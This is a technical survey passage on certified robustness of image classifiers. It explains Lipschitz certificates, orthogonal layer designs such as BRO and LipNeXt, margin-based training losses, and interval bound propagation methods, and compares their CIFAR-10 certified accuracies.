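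Lipschitz-bounded networks are harder to train because their scores can change only slowly as the input changes, which makes large logit margins difficult to produce. Designers therefore try to build networks that use all the change the bound allows. The training loss then determines which images get the larger margins.

### The certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores for an image x, L the Lipschitz constant of F in the ℓ2 norm, and φ(x) the logit margin when x is correctly classified. A perturbation δ changes the scores by Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x), and ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ by the definition of L.

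The true class's lead over a rival shrinks fastest when the true score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount, while all other scores stay put. Each of the two then moves by ‖Δ‖₂/√2, so the lead shrinks by √2‖Δ‖₂, which is at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. Before the perturbation, the lead over every rival was at least φ(x). It therefore stays positive, and the prediction stays the same, whenever

‖δ‖₂ < φ(x) / (√2·L).

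The right-hand side is the certified radius. In a network with L = 1, a logit margin of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.9/1.414 = 0.64, and a radius of 1 needs a margin of 1.41.

The earlier linear classifier, with φ = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, shows that the bound can be exact. Let the two class scores be φ/(5√2) and −φ/(5√2), which makes L = 1. At the point (1, 1), the scores are 0.71 and −0.71, so the logit margin is 1.41. The certified radius is therefore 1, which equals the input margin.

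In a deep network, the certified radius is usually smaller than the input margin. Brau and colleagues explain that, with two classes, the radius equals the margin only if the score difference shrinks at the maximum rate the Lipschitz bound allows all the way to the decision boundary. If the difference shrinks more slowly anywhere along the way, the boundary lies beyond the certified radius.

### Why ordinary networks get poor bounds

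Finding L exactly for an ordinary network is NP-hard (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*). The constant of a single layer is much easier to find. For a linear layer, it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix stretches any input, and for ReLU it is 1. The constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, so multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L.

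This product is usually far too large, because it assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs give a product of about a million. A logit margin of 10 would then certify a radius below 0.00001, whereas the true constant would certify a radius of 7.07.

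Tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constant give larger certified radii. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes a separate constant for the neighbourhood of each image, valid for perturbations that stay inside that neighbourhood. In a test on MNIST digits, the mean certified radius was about six times that from a cruder bound. But if training has left the boundary close to the data, even a perfect estimate gives a small radius.

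We could also divide each weight matrix by its largest stretch factor, so that every layer has a constant of 1. Dividing both layers in the example above by 2 makes the product 1, but the pair then shrinks every input to a quarter of its length, so the bound is still four times too large.

Orthogonal layers avoid this waste. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, so it preserves the length of its input: ‖Wx‖₂² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖₂². Since each layer preserves length in every direction, a chain of orthogonal layers has a joint Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Gradients also keep their length when backpropagated through these layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

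The activation functions between the layers should preserve length too. ReLU does not, because it sets negative values to zero. Most Lipschitz networks use MaxMin, which sorts the values in pairs, with the larger one first. Brau and colleagues note that ReLU regains its expressive power in residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. With ReLU, these networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

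### One orthogonal layer in detail

An ordinary gradient step would destroy a weight matrix's orthogonality. The usual solution is to let training adjust an unrestricted matrix V and compute an orthogonal W from it. Lai and colleagues' block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer uses the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V has more rows than columns. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects an input onto the space that the columns of V span. Subtracting this projection once would remove that part of the input, and subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so W is a reflection. P is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I.

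For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and (1, 1) to (−0.2, −1.4), and both vectors keep their original lengths. The layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 1 whatever values training gives V, as long as V's columns are linearly independent. V can't be square, because P would then be the identity and W would always be −I.

One reflection can't produce every orthogonal matrix. For instance, it can't produce a quarter-turn, but two reflections in a row can. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of BRO layers were competitive with those built from other orthogonal layers.

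Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. The BRO layer therefore takes the Fourier transform of the image and the kernel, which turns the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each spatial frequency. It applies the reflection formula to each matrix and transforms the result back. Lai and colleagues prove that the resulting convolution is orthogonal.

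Earlier layer designs use other formulas for W. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A = V − Vᵀ, also gives an orthogonal matrix, but Luo and colleagues note that it can't produce one with an eigenvalue of −1. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) uses a truncated infinite series and layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) uses an iterative approximation, and both can leave small errors in the Lipschitz constant. The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) only rescales the columns of V so that the constant is at most 1, but training tends to bring the matrix close to orthogonal.

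### LipNeXt's rotations and shifts

Recomputing W from V at every training step is slow. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by storing each orthogonal matrix X directly, without V, and updating it so that it stays orthogonal.

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to X. Subtracting a multiple of G from X would generally leave the set of orthogonal matrices. The update instead keeps only the part of G that points along this set, which corresponds to the matrix S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −S. Up to a constant factor in the step size η, the update is

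X ← X · exp(−ηS), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always a rotation, so the new X is orthogonal as well.

The full exponential takes a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of its series are enough. In two dimensions, a step that rotates by 0.03 radians stretches every length by 0.045% if we keep only I + A, and by about 0.00001% if we include A²/2. LipNeXt stops at the squared term for the smallest steps and adds the third and fourth powers for larger ones. It computes the full exponential only when the square root of the sum of A's squared entries is 1 or more.

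Small errors still accumulate, so at the end of every epoch LipNeXt replaces each X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. It also adapts Lookahead, a technique that periodically averages the current weights with earlier ones. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break orthogonality, so LipNeXt returns to the earlier matrix and applies half of the accumulated rotation. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255 fell from 43.3% to 42.0% without the end-of-epoch correction, and to 42.7% without the averaging.

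This update works on square matrices but not on convolution kernels, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues considered convolutions that process each channel (feature map) separately and wrap around at the image's edges. They proved that such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it only shifts the channel and possibly reverses its sign.

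The theorem is slightly too general as stated, because the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths on a ring of three pixels. For a kernel k pixels wide, the theorem holds on images at least 2k − 1 pixels in each direction, so the exception hardly matters in practice.

LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block works as follows:

1. Add a learned number to each position, the same for all channels, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
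2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Information travels one pixel per block, so distant pixels can interact once the network is deep enough.

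Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 32.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered both, to 79.0% and 38.3% respectively, perhaps because no channel then retains a feature's original position. The choice of activation function and edge treatment changed the results by only about one percentage point.

### Which pictures does the loss push?

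A Lipschitz constant of 1 makes it possible to certify robustness, but it does not make the certified radius large. The training loss has to increase the logit margin, and the available losses differ mainly in which images' margins they increase and by how much.

The simplest loss is the hinge loss, max(0, √2·L·r − φ(x)), where r is the target radius. Its gradient with respect to the margin φ(x) is the same for every picture with a certified radius below r, including misclassified ones, and zero for pictures with a radius beyond r.

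Lipschitz-margin training, introduced by Tsuzuku and colleagues in 2018, makes this cut-off gradual. It subtracts an offset m = √2·L·r from the true class's score before applying cross-entropy. An image counts as safely classified only if its logit margin is well above m. If the network's L is not fixed, training can also lower the loss by reducing L, which shrinks the offset.

The 2022 paper that introduced AOL added a temperature t, which divides all the scores after the offset. With two classes, the loss becomes

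t · log(1 + exp((m − φ(x))/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t approaches 0. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, set both m and t to 0.25, which in a 1-Lipschitz network corresponds to a target radius of 45/255. The table shows how strongly the loss pushes the logit margin up at this offset, for three temperatures and for the hinge.

| Certified radius of the picture | Hinge | t = 0.05 | t = 0.25 | t = 1 |
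|---|---|---|---|---|
| misclassified (φ = −0.25) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 36/255 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 72/255 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 108/255 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

At t = 1, the loss gradient for an image that already has a radius of 108/255 is almost three quarters as large as for an image on the decision boundary. At t = 0.05, it is practically zero. A high temperature should therefore enlarge radii that are already large, at the expense of difficult images. This matches Brau and colleagues' account, in which higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more than lower temperatures do.

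GloRo (2021) certifies predictions by adding an extra class, whose score is the second-highest score plus √2·L·r. The network abstains when the extra class scores highest, which happens exactly when the picture's certified radius is below r. For example, if L = 1, r = 0.5 and the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.5, the extra class scores 1.5 + 0.71 = 2.21, so the network abstains. The certified radius in this case is only 0.35. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes, including the extra one, so it focuses most on pictures that the network misclassifies or abstains on.

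A uniform offset also wastes some training effort on classes that pose no threat. Suppose an image's true class scores 1.0 and its rivals score 0.7 and −1.0. Lowering the true score by 0.6 leaves the distant rival with about 9% of the probability at t = 1, so the loss keeps pushing that rival's score down. If the offset didn't apply to that rival, its probability would be about 5%.

The EMMA loss (2023) replaces the uniform offset with a separate one for each wrong class, recalculated for every image. Brau and colleagues say this requires the large radius against the wrong class that is close. LipNeXt uses EMMA, and in its ImageNet experiments Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify. Their ablations keep EMMA fixed while varying the network and optimiser, so they don't measure how much the loss contributes.

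CRM, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2023, maximises a dynamic margin while regularising the Lipschitz constant L, and so trains both parts of the certificate, according to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Penalising L discourages the network from scaling up its scores to increase the margin. The earlier large-margin method was weak against this scaling because it treated the slope as a constant. In a network with L fixed at 1, the architecture prevents it.

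Certificate regularisation (2022) has no target radius. It subtracts γ · max(φ(x), 0) from the cross-entropy, where γ is a weight, so every correctly classified picture gets an extra push of γ, however large its margin. Lai and colleagues object that this push appears abruptly when a picture crosses the boundary and can dominate the gradient.

BRONet, a network of BRO layers, is trained with a logit-annealing loss that pushes less on images whose margins are already well above the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest. BRONet's developers, who proposed the loss, argue that a Lipschitz network has limited complexity and can't give every image a large margin. They report that the loss is highly effective.

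Comparing finished networks supports a more cautious conclusion. LiResNet comes from the group that introduced EMMA. On CIFAR-10, BRONet is 0.8 points ahead of LiResNet at 36/255 and 0.9 ahead at 72/255, but 0.4 behind at 108/255. The two networks also have different layers, so the loss may not be the cause. Still, one would expect this pattern from a loss that stops increasing an image's margin once it is large.

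Prach and Lampert showed how much the loss can matter by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two settings of the same loss. The loss divides the scores by the sum of their standard deviation across classes and a constant c, then applies cross-entropy with an offset. With c = 0, the network had 93.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. With c = 0.1, it had 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius.

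With c = 0, the loss ignores the overall scale of the scores, so the network can classify correctly with tiny logit margins, which certify almost nothing. With c = 0.1, scores whose spread is far below 0.1 stay small after the division, so the network has to spread them out to lower the loss. None of the tested settings did well on both measures.

### Trading one radius for another

Hu and colleagues collected the following CIFAR-10 results for models trained without generated images. The last four columns give clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three radii, in percent.

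| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 18M | 77.1 | 64.3 | 49.5 | 36.3 |
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
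| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. The larger LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 13.4 points higher than AOL's, but its certified accuracy at that radius is 5.7 points lower. At 108/255, AOL certifies 68% of the pictures it classifies correctly, compared with 51% for the larger LipNeXt. The two networks' certified accuracy curves seem to cross at a radius of about 83/255, or 0.33, with straight lines drawn between the measured points.

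Which of the two networks is more robust depends on the radius. A study that reports results only at radius 36/255 would rank AOL near the bottom. SLL, which combines AOL's rescaling with residual layers, shows the same pattern.

The table doesn't show whether AOL's advantage comes from its layers or its loss, but another comparison suggests that the layers matter less. Lai and colleagues evaluated seven kinds of Lipschitz layer, not including AOL, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. At 108/255, all seven fell between 52.2% and 54.5%. SLL leads Cayley by 15 points at this radius in the table above, but in this comparison Cayley reached 54.3% and SLL 53.3%. Most of SLL's lead in the table probably came from the way the networks were trained or from their size.

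Making LipNeXt four times larger involves the same trade-off, raising clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowering certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but not on new ones. They then added training data to counter it.

### What generated pictures add

A diffusion model generated the extra images in the style of CIFAR-10. The models in the first two rows below use the same LipNeXt architecture and type of loss, so the difference between their results is mainly due to the data.

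| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256M, no generated pictures | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256M, with generated pictures | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512M, with generated pictures | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The gain from extra data grows with the radius, from 3.2 points of clean accuracy to 11.6 points at radius 108/255. With that data, LipNeXt beats AOL at every radius in the table, although AOL was trained without it. Doubling the network's size then adds 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 at 108/255, so on CIFAR-10 size seems to help mainly near radius 0.

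On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the same generated-data approach raised the 256M network's clean accuracy by 4.7 points. Its certified accuracy rose by 7.1 points at a radius of 36/255 but by only 5.3 points at 108/255.

These images also add information from outside CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert note that their creators generated a million images and filtered them with a model trained on 940 million images. A network trained on the generated images therefore isn't directly comparable with one trained only on the 50,000 original images.

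### Why robust networks need more data

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Longer training on the same data helped much less, and the benefit levelled off.

The rule can't hold indefinitely, because certified accuracy can't exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve had already begun to flatten. The rule also seems to overestimate how much generated pictures help. Adding a million pictures to 50,000 is a little over four doublings, which should raise certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 22 points, but LipNeXt gained only 6. Generated pictures may help less than real ones, or the curve may flatten well before 100%. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing returns when they trained 1-Lipschitz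 networks on more generated pictures without making the networks larger. A smoothed classifier kept improving, though they estimated its robustness without certifying it.

Experiments contradict the alternative explanation that Lipschitz networks are too restricted to fit the data. With the offset set to √2, for a target radius of 1, and 3,000 epochs of training on unaltered images, one network had almost perfect certified accuracy at radius 1 on the CIFAR-10 training set. Its test results were much worse at every radius. These findings also contradict an earlier paper by the same two researchers, *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), which held that fitting the training set seemed to be a bigger challenge for such networks than generalising.

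This weakens the case for logit annealing, which depends on the network's capacity being scarce. The network had enough capacity for 50,000 images, at least with very long training. A network trained on a normal schedule may still run short of capacity, and a much larger dataset would need a larger network.

Prach and Lampert also constructed a problem that shows why robustness can require so much more data. Each input has d values. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is a fixed but arbitrary function of them. The last value is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can classify every input correctly from that sign alone, but a tiny perturbation can remove the sign, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function.

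With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses d = 23, so the first 22 values can form about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and a classifier can only guess on the rest. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

CIFAR-10 somewhat resembles this problem. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions in the input space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 of the 3,072 components leaves about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on that remainder classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network had just 9% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A perturbation of that size can erase most of the differences useful for classification.

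The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, which was enough for a 1-Lipschitz network to certify 64% of the training pictures but only 31% of the test pictures. The large differences along these components can support a robust classifier on pictures it has seen, but they are much less informative about new ones.

According to *Pay attention to your loss* (2021), the training loss of a 1-Lipschitz classifier approaches its test loss as the training set grows. The paper doesn't give a rate, but says it should depend on settings such as the loss's temperature and margin.

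Prach and Lampert estimate that the nearest-neighbour classifier Park and colleagues tried would need an unattainable amount of data. Extrapolating from how distances shrink as CIFAR-10 grows, they estimate that it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1. This figure is not a limit for trained networks, because they generalise better.

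## How are margins certified by tracking intervals through the layers?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks a separate range for every value inside the network, whereas a Lipschitz certificate uses one number to bound how far each layer can stretch a change. IBP suits perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm, because an ℓ∞ limit of r means that each input value lies within r of its original.

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed IBP into a practical training method. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b turns intervals with centres μ and half-widths h into intervals with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|h, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives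 the new interval. At the output, we subtract the highest possible score of each rival class from the lowest possible score of the true class. If every result is positive, no perturbation within r can change the prediction. The calculation takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network.

### Where the intervals lose

Consider a network with two inputs and two classes whose logit margin is

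m = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

At the point (0.8, 0.3), the first unit outputs 0.5 and the second 0.1, so m = 0.4. If each input can change by up to r, the first unit outputs at least 0.5 − 2r and the second at most 0.1 + 2r. The lower bound on m is therefore 0.4 − 4r, so intervals certify only radii below 0.1.

The true distance to the boundary is 0.2. While both units are active, x₁ cancels and m = 1 − 2x₂, which reaches zero at x₂ = 0.5. If the second unit is inactive, m = x₁ − x₂, which stays positive for every r below 0.25. So (0.8, 0.5) is one of the nearest boundary points.

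Interval tracking certifies only half the distance because it treats the two units as independent. At r = 0.1, the first unit is lowest at (0.7, 0.4) and the second is highest at (0.9, 0.4), but x₁ can't be 0.7 and 0.9 at once. A change in x₁ moves both units by the same amount and leaves m unchanged, but the interval calculation treats it as lowering m twice, once through each unit.

Bounding the class scores separately can add another error of this kind. If the two units output a and b and the final layer computes the scores a + b and 2b, the difference between the scores is still m, but separate bounds on them certify only radii below 0.05. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the subtraction into the final layer and bounding the difference directly, which raises the limit back to 0.1.

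The error can also compound with depth. Rotating a plane by 45 degrees widens a square box of intervals by a factor of √2. Eight such rotations return every point to its starting place, but the intervals end up 16 times too wide. So orthogonal layers, which are ideal for ℓ2 Lipschitz bounds, can give loose interval bounds.

A verifier can recover the lost distance by splitting the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. At r = 0.15, intervals give a lower bound of −0.2 on m, which is too low to certify the point. If we bound m separately for inputs where the second unit is on and inputs where it is off, m is at least 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which certifies the point. Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially. Current verifiers need fewer splits because they use linear bounds, which track how each value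 depends on the inputs and so preserve cancellations like that of x₁.

### Training on the bound

IBP training minimises

κ · loss(scores) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores),

where the loss is cross-entropy and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. The worst-case scores put the true class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound.

This can enlarge the certified radius by moving the boundary away from the data or by changing the network so that the intervals bound its outputs more tightly. Near (0.8, 0.3), a single linear layer computing 1 − 2x₂ would have the same logit margin as the two units above, but intervals would certify it up to the full radius of 0.2. Since the half-widths depend on absolute weights, training on the bound favours networks whose effects don't have to cancel between layers.

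Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, measure this with propagation tightness, the half-width of the best possible output interval divided by the half-width from IBP. They compute it after replacing the network with a local linear approximation. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 for the two units and 1 for the single layer.

Wide intervals at the start of training would dominate the loss, and training could reduce that loss most easily by switching off units and shrinking weights. Gowal and colleagues therefore start at r = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and raise r slowly while lowering κ from 1 to 1/2. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) later measured the effect of removing the gradual increase in r from FastIBP, a faster version of IBP training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.9% to 33.4%, and the average certified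 radius fell by more than a quarter.

With these schedules, Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. However, IBP greatly reduces clean accuracy. In the CTBench comparison, which uses one seven-layer convolutional network throughout, ordinary training reached 91.3% clean accuracy, while IBP reached 67.5% when trained for 2/255 and 48.5% when trained for 8/255.

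Adversarial training alone kept 88.7% and 78.7%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test pictures within 1,000 seconds each. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested similar networks on 500 pictures and certified 1.2% at 2/255 and none at 8/255. The network trained for 2/255 withstood attacks on 73% of the full test set, so current methods cannot prove most of its apparent robustness.

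### Training at each picture's own radius

Standard IBP training uses the same r for every image, although some are much harder to certify than others. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. All six networks failed on the same 452 of the 10,000 test digits, whereas independent failures would have produced almost no such overlap.

Adaptive Certified Training (ACERT), by Nurlanov and colleagues, uses a separate radius for each image. Let B(x, r) be the interval lower bound on the logit margin of image x. B falls continuously as r grows, so the largest radius that intervals can certify is the R at which B(x, R) = 0, and ACERT searches for this R. Misclassified images get R = 0, and R is capped at a chosen value. Two iterations of a standard root-finding method are accurate enough, but a training step still takes about 3.3 times as long as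 with FastIBP.

Differentiating B(x, R) = 0 with respect to the network's weights θ gives

∇_θR = ∇_θB / |∂B/∂r|.

This has the same form as the margin gradient that DyART uses at boundary points found by an attack, but here R is a proven lower bound on the input margin. In the two-unit example, B = 0.4 − 4r and R = 0.1. The denominator is 4, so raising B by 0.04 increases the certified radius by 0.01.

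ACERT's actual loss is the cross-entropy of the worst-case scores at R, which leaves out the denominator. As in MMA, this gives extra influence to pictures whose bounds fall steeply. Training at R also reduces the influence of pictures that are far from certifiable at the full radius. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to B has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(B)). For a correctly classified picture with B = −5 at the full radius, the magnitude would be 0.99 at that radius, but ACERT trains the picture at its own smaller radius, where B = 0 and the magnitude is 0.5. Misclassified pictures train at radius 0, where B is negative, so the magnitude stays above 0.5.

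The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with a cap of 8.8/255. The fixed-radius method is FastIBP.

| Training | Clean-loss weight κ | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 0 | 48.9% | 3.63/255 |
| Fixed radius | 0.8 | 62.8% | 3.58/255 |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.2% | 3.68/255 |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.6% | 3.63/255 |

At κ = 0, ACERT gains 13 points of clean accuracy over fixed-radius training and has a slightly larger average radius. The accuracy lead shrinks to 1.8 points when the fixed-radius method also gets a suitable κ. ACERT does better when high clean accuracy matters more. At 75% clean accuracy, its average radius is about 1.6/255, twice that of fixed-radius training.

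At κ = 0, ACERT's certified accuracy almost certainly falls below the other method's at some larger radii. Its curve starts 13 points higher, but the average radii, and so the areas under the two certified-accuracy curves, are almost equal. Nurlanov and colleagues don't report certified accuracy at a set radius, so the size of the loss at 8/255 is unclear. They also certified every network with intervals alone, which puts methods designed for branch and bound at a disadvantage.

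### Mixing attacks with intervals

Attacks underestimate the worst-case loss and intervals overestimate it, so most current methods combine the two. SABR first attacks the image to find an adversarial example, then propagates intervals only from a small box around that example. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss, while CC-IBP averages the logit margins instead of the losses.

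In the example at r = 0.15, the true worst margin is 0.1, which a simple attack finds, while the interval bound is −0.2. A SABR box one tenth as wide as the full one gives 0.07, as does CC-IBP with a weight of one tenth on the interval bound. Both estimates are much closer to the true margin, but in general they can exceed it, so they don't certify robustness. The certificate comes from running a verifier on the trained network.

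Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the last hidden layer to match the teacher's. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with one that matches the class probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the clean image. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the logit margin grows, whereas this one is lowest at a finite margin set by the teacher. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, that margin is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1.

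The next table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, in percent. The first four rows are from CTBench, and the CC-Dist row gives De Palma's averages over six runs. The last two rows come from the AD-CERT paper, which quotes the SortNet figures from earlier work.

| Training | Clean, trained for 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, trained for 8/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
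| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 | 57.1 | 48.3 | 32.6 |
| SABR | 77.9 | 63.6 | 52.7 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 9 points more than plain IBP and has much higher clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 10 points below the 75% ceiling estimated from Bayes error. At 8/255, its lead over IBP is only about half a point, and it certified 35.6% in a second comparison in the same paper. De Palma's 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist at this radius is ±0.5 points, so differences this small may be noise. The newer methods do improve clean accuracy at 8/255 by 4 to 7 points.

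SortNet, the exception at 8/255, is a 1-Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ norm and doesn't use ReLU units or intervals. A perturbation of size r can change each score by at most r, so half the logit margin is a certified radius. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255. At 2/255, however, SortNet does little better than IBP.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with an automatic search. At radius 8/255, IBP reached 35.4% certified accuracy and 51.0% clean accuracy, and none of the newer methods they tested certified more. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They also note that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. Every method did worse when Kaulen et al. tuned on separate images, so the certified accuracies in the table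 are probably somewhat too high.

### Do tighter bounds still help at 8/255?

CROWN-IBP trains with intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output, and can shift back to plain intervals as training proceeds. After Kaulen and colleagues retuned it, its certified accuracy was 60.9% at 2/255, against 56.0% for IBP. At 8/255 it was 34.4%, a point less than IBP. The best settings at 2/255 kept more weight on the tighter bounds to the end of training, while those at 8/255 reduced it almost to zero. One explanation, which Mao and colleagues cite from earlier work, is that tighter bounds make the training loss discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the network's weights.

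Tighter bounds after training can't raise certified accuracy much at 8/255 either. The network trained with MTL-IBP in CTBench withstood attacks on 36.0% of images, and the verifier certified 35.4%, so a perfect verifier would add at most 0.6 percentage points. The gap between the two figures is 3.3 points at 2/255.

The limit at 8/255 therefore seems to come from the networks this training produces. Mao and colleagues found much higher propagation tightness in networks trained for larger radii. At small radii, the networks with the lowest tightness certified the most images, presumably because branch and bound could resolve the few undecided units. This pattern did not hold at large radii, where loosening the constraint carelessly could reduce certified accuracy. The constraint also lowers accuracy, both on clean images and under attack. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 had 73.6% clean accuracy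 and withstood AutoAttack on 42.0% of images, compared with 53.7% and 36.7% for the network trained from it. Tighter bounds could still help if researchers found a way to train with them at this radius.

### Smoothing converted to ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate covers the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 if its radius is at least 1.74. CAT-RS, which had the highest average certified radius in the earlier comparison of smoothed classifiers, certifies 22.0% of images at radius 1.75 with σ = 1. At 8/255, AD-CERT certifies 35.8% and SortNet 40.4%. Both also have higher clean accuracy than CAT-RS, and their guarantees are deterministic.

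The gap is smaller at 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43. MACER at σ = 0.25 certifies 55.8% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least that much at 0.43, with about the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT. A smoothed classifier tuned for radius 0.43 might come closer to AD-CERT's 65.1%.

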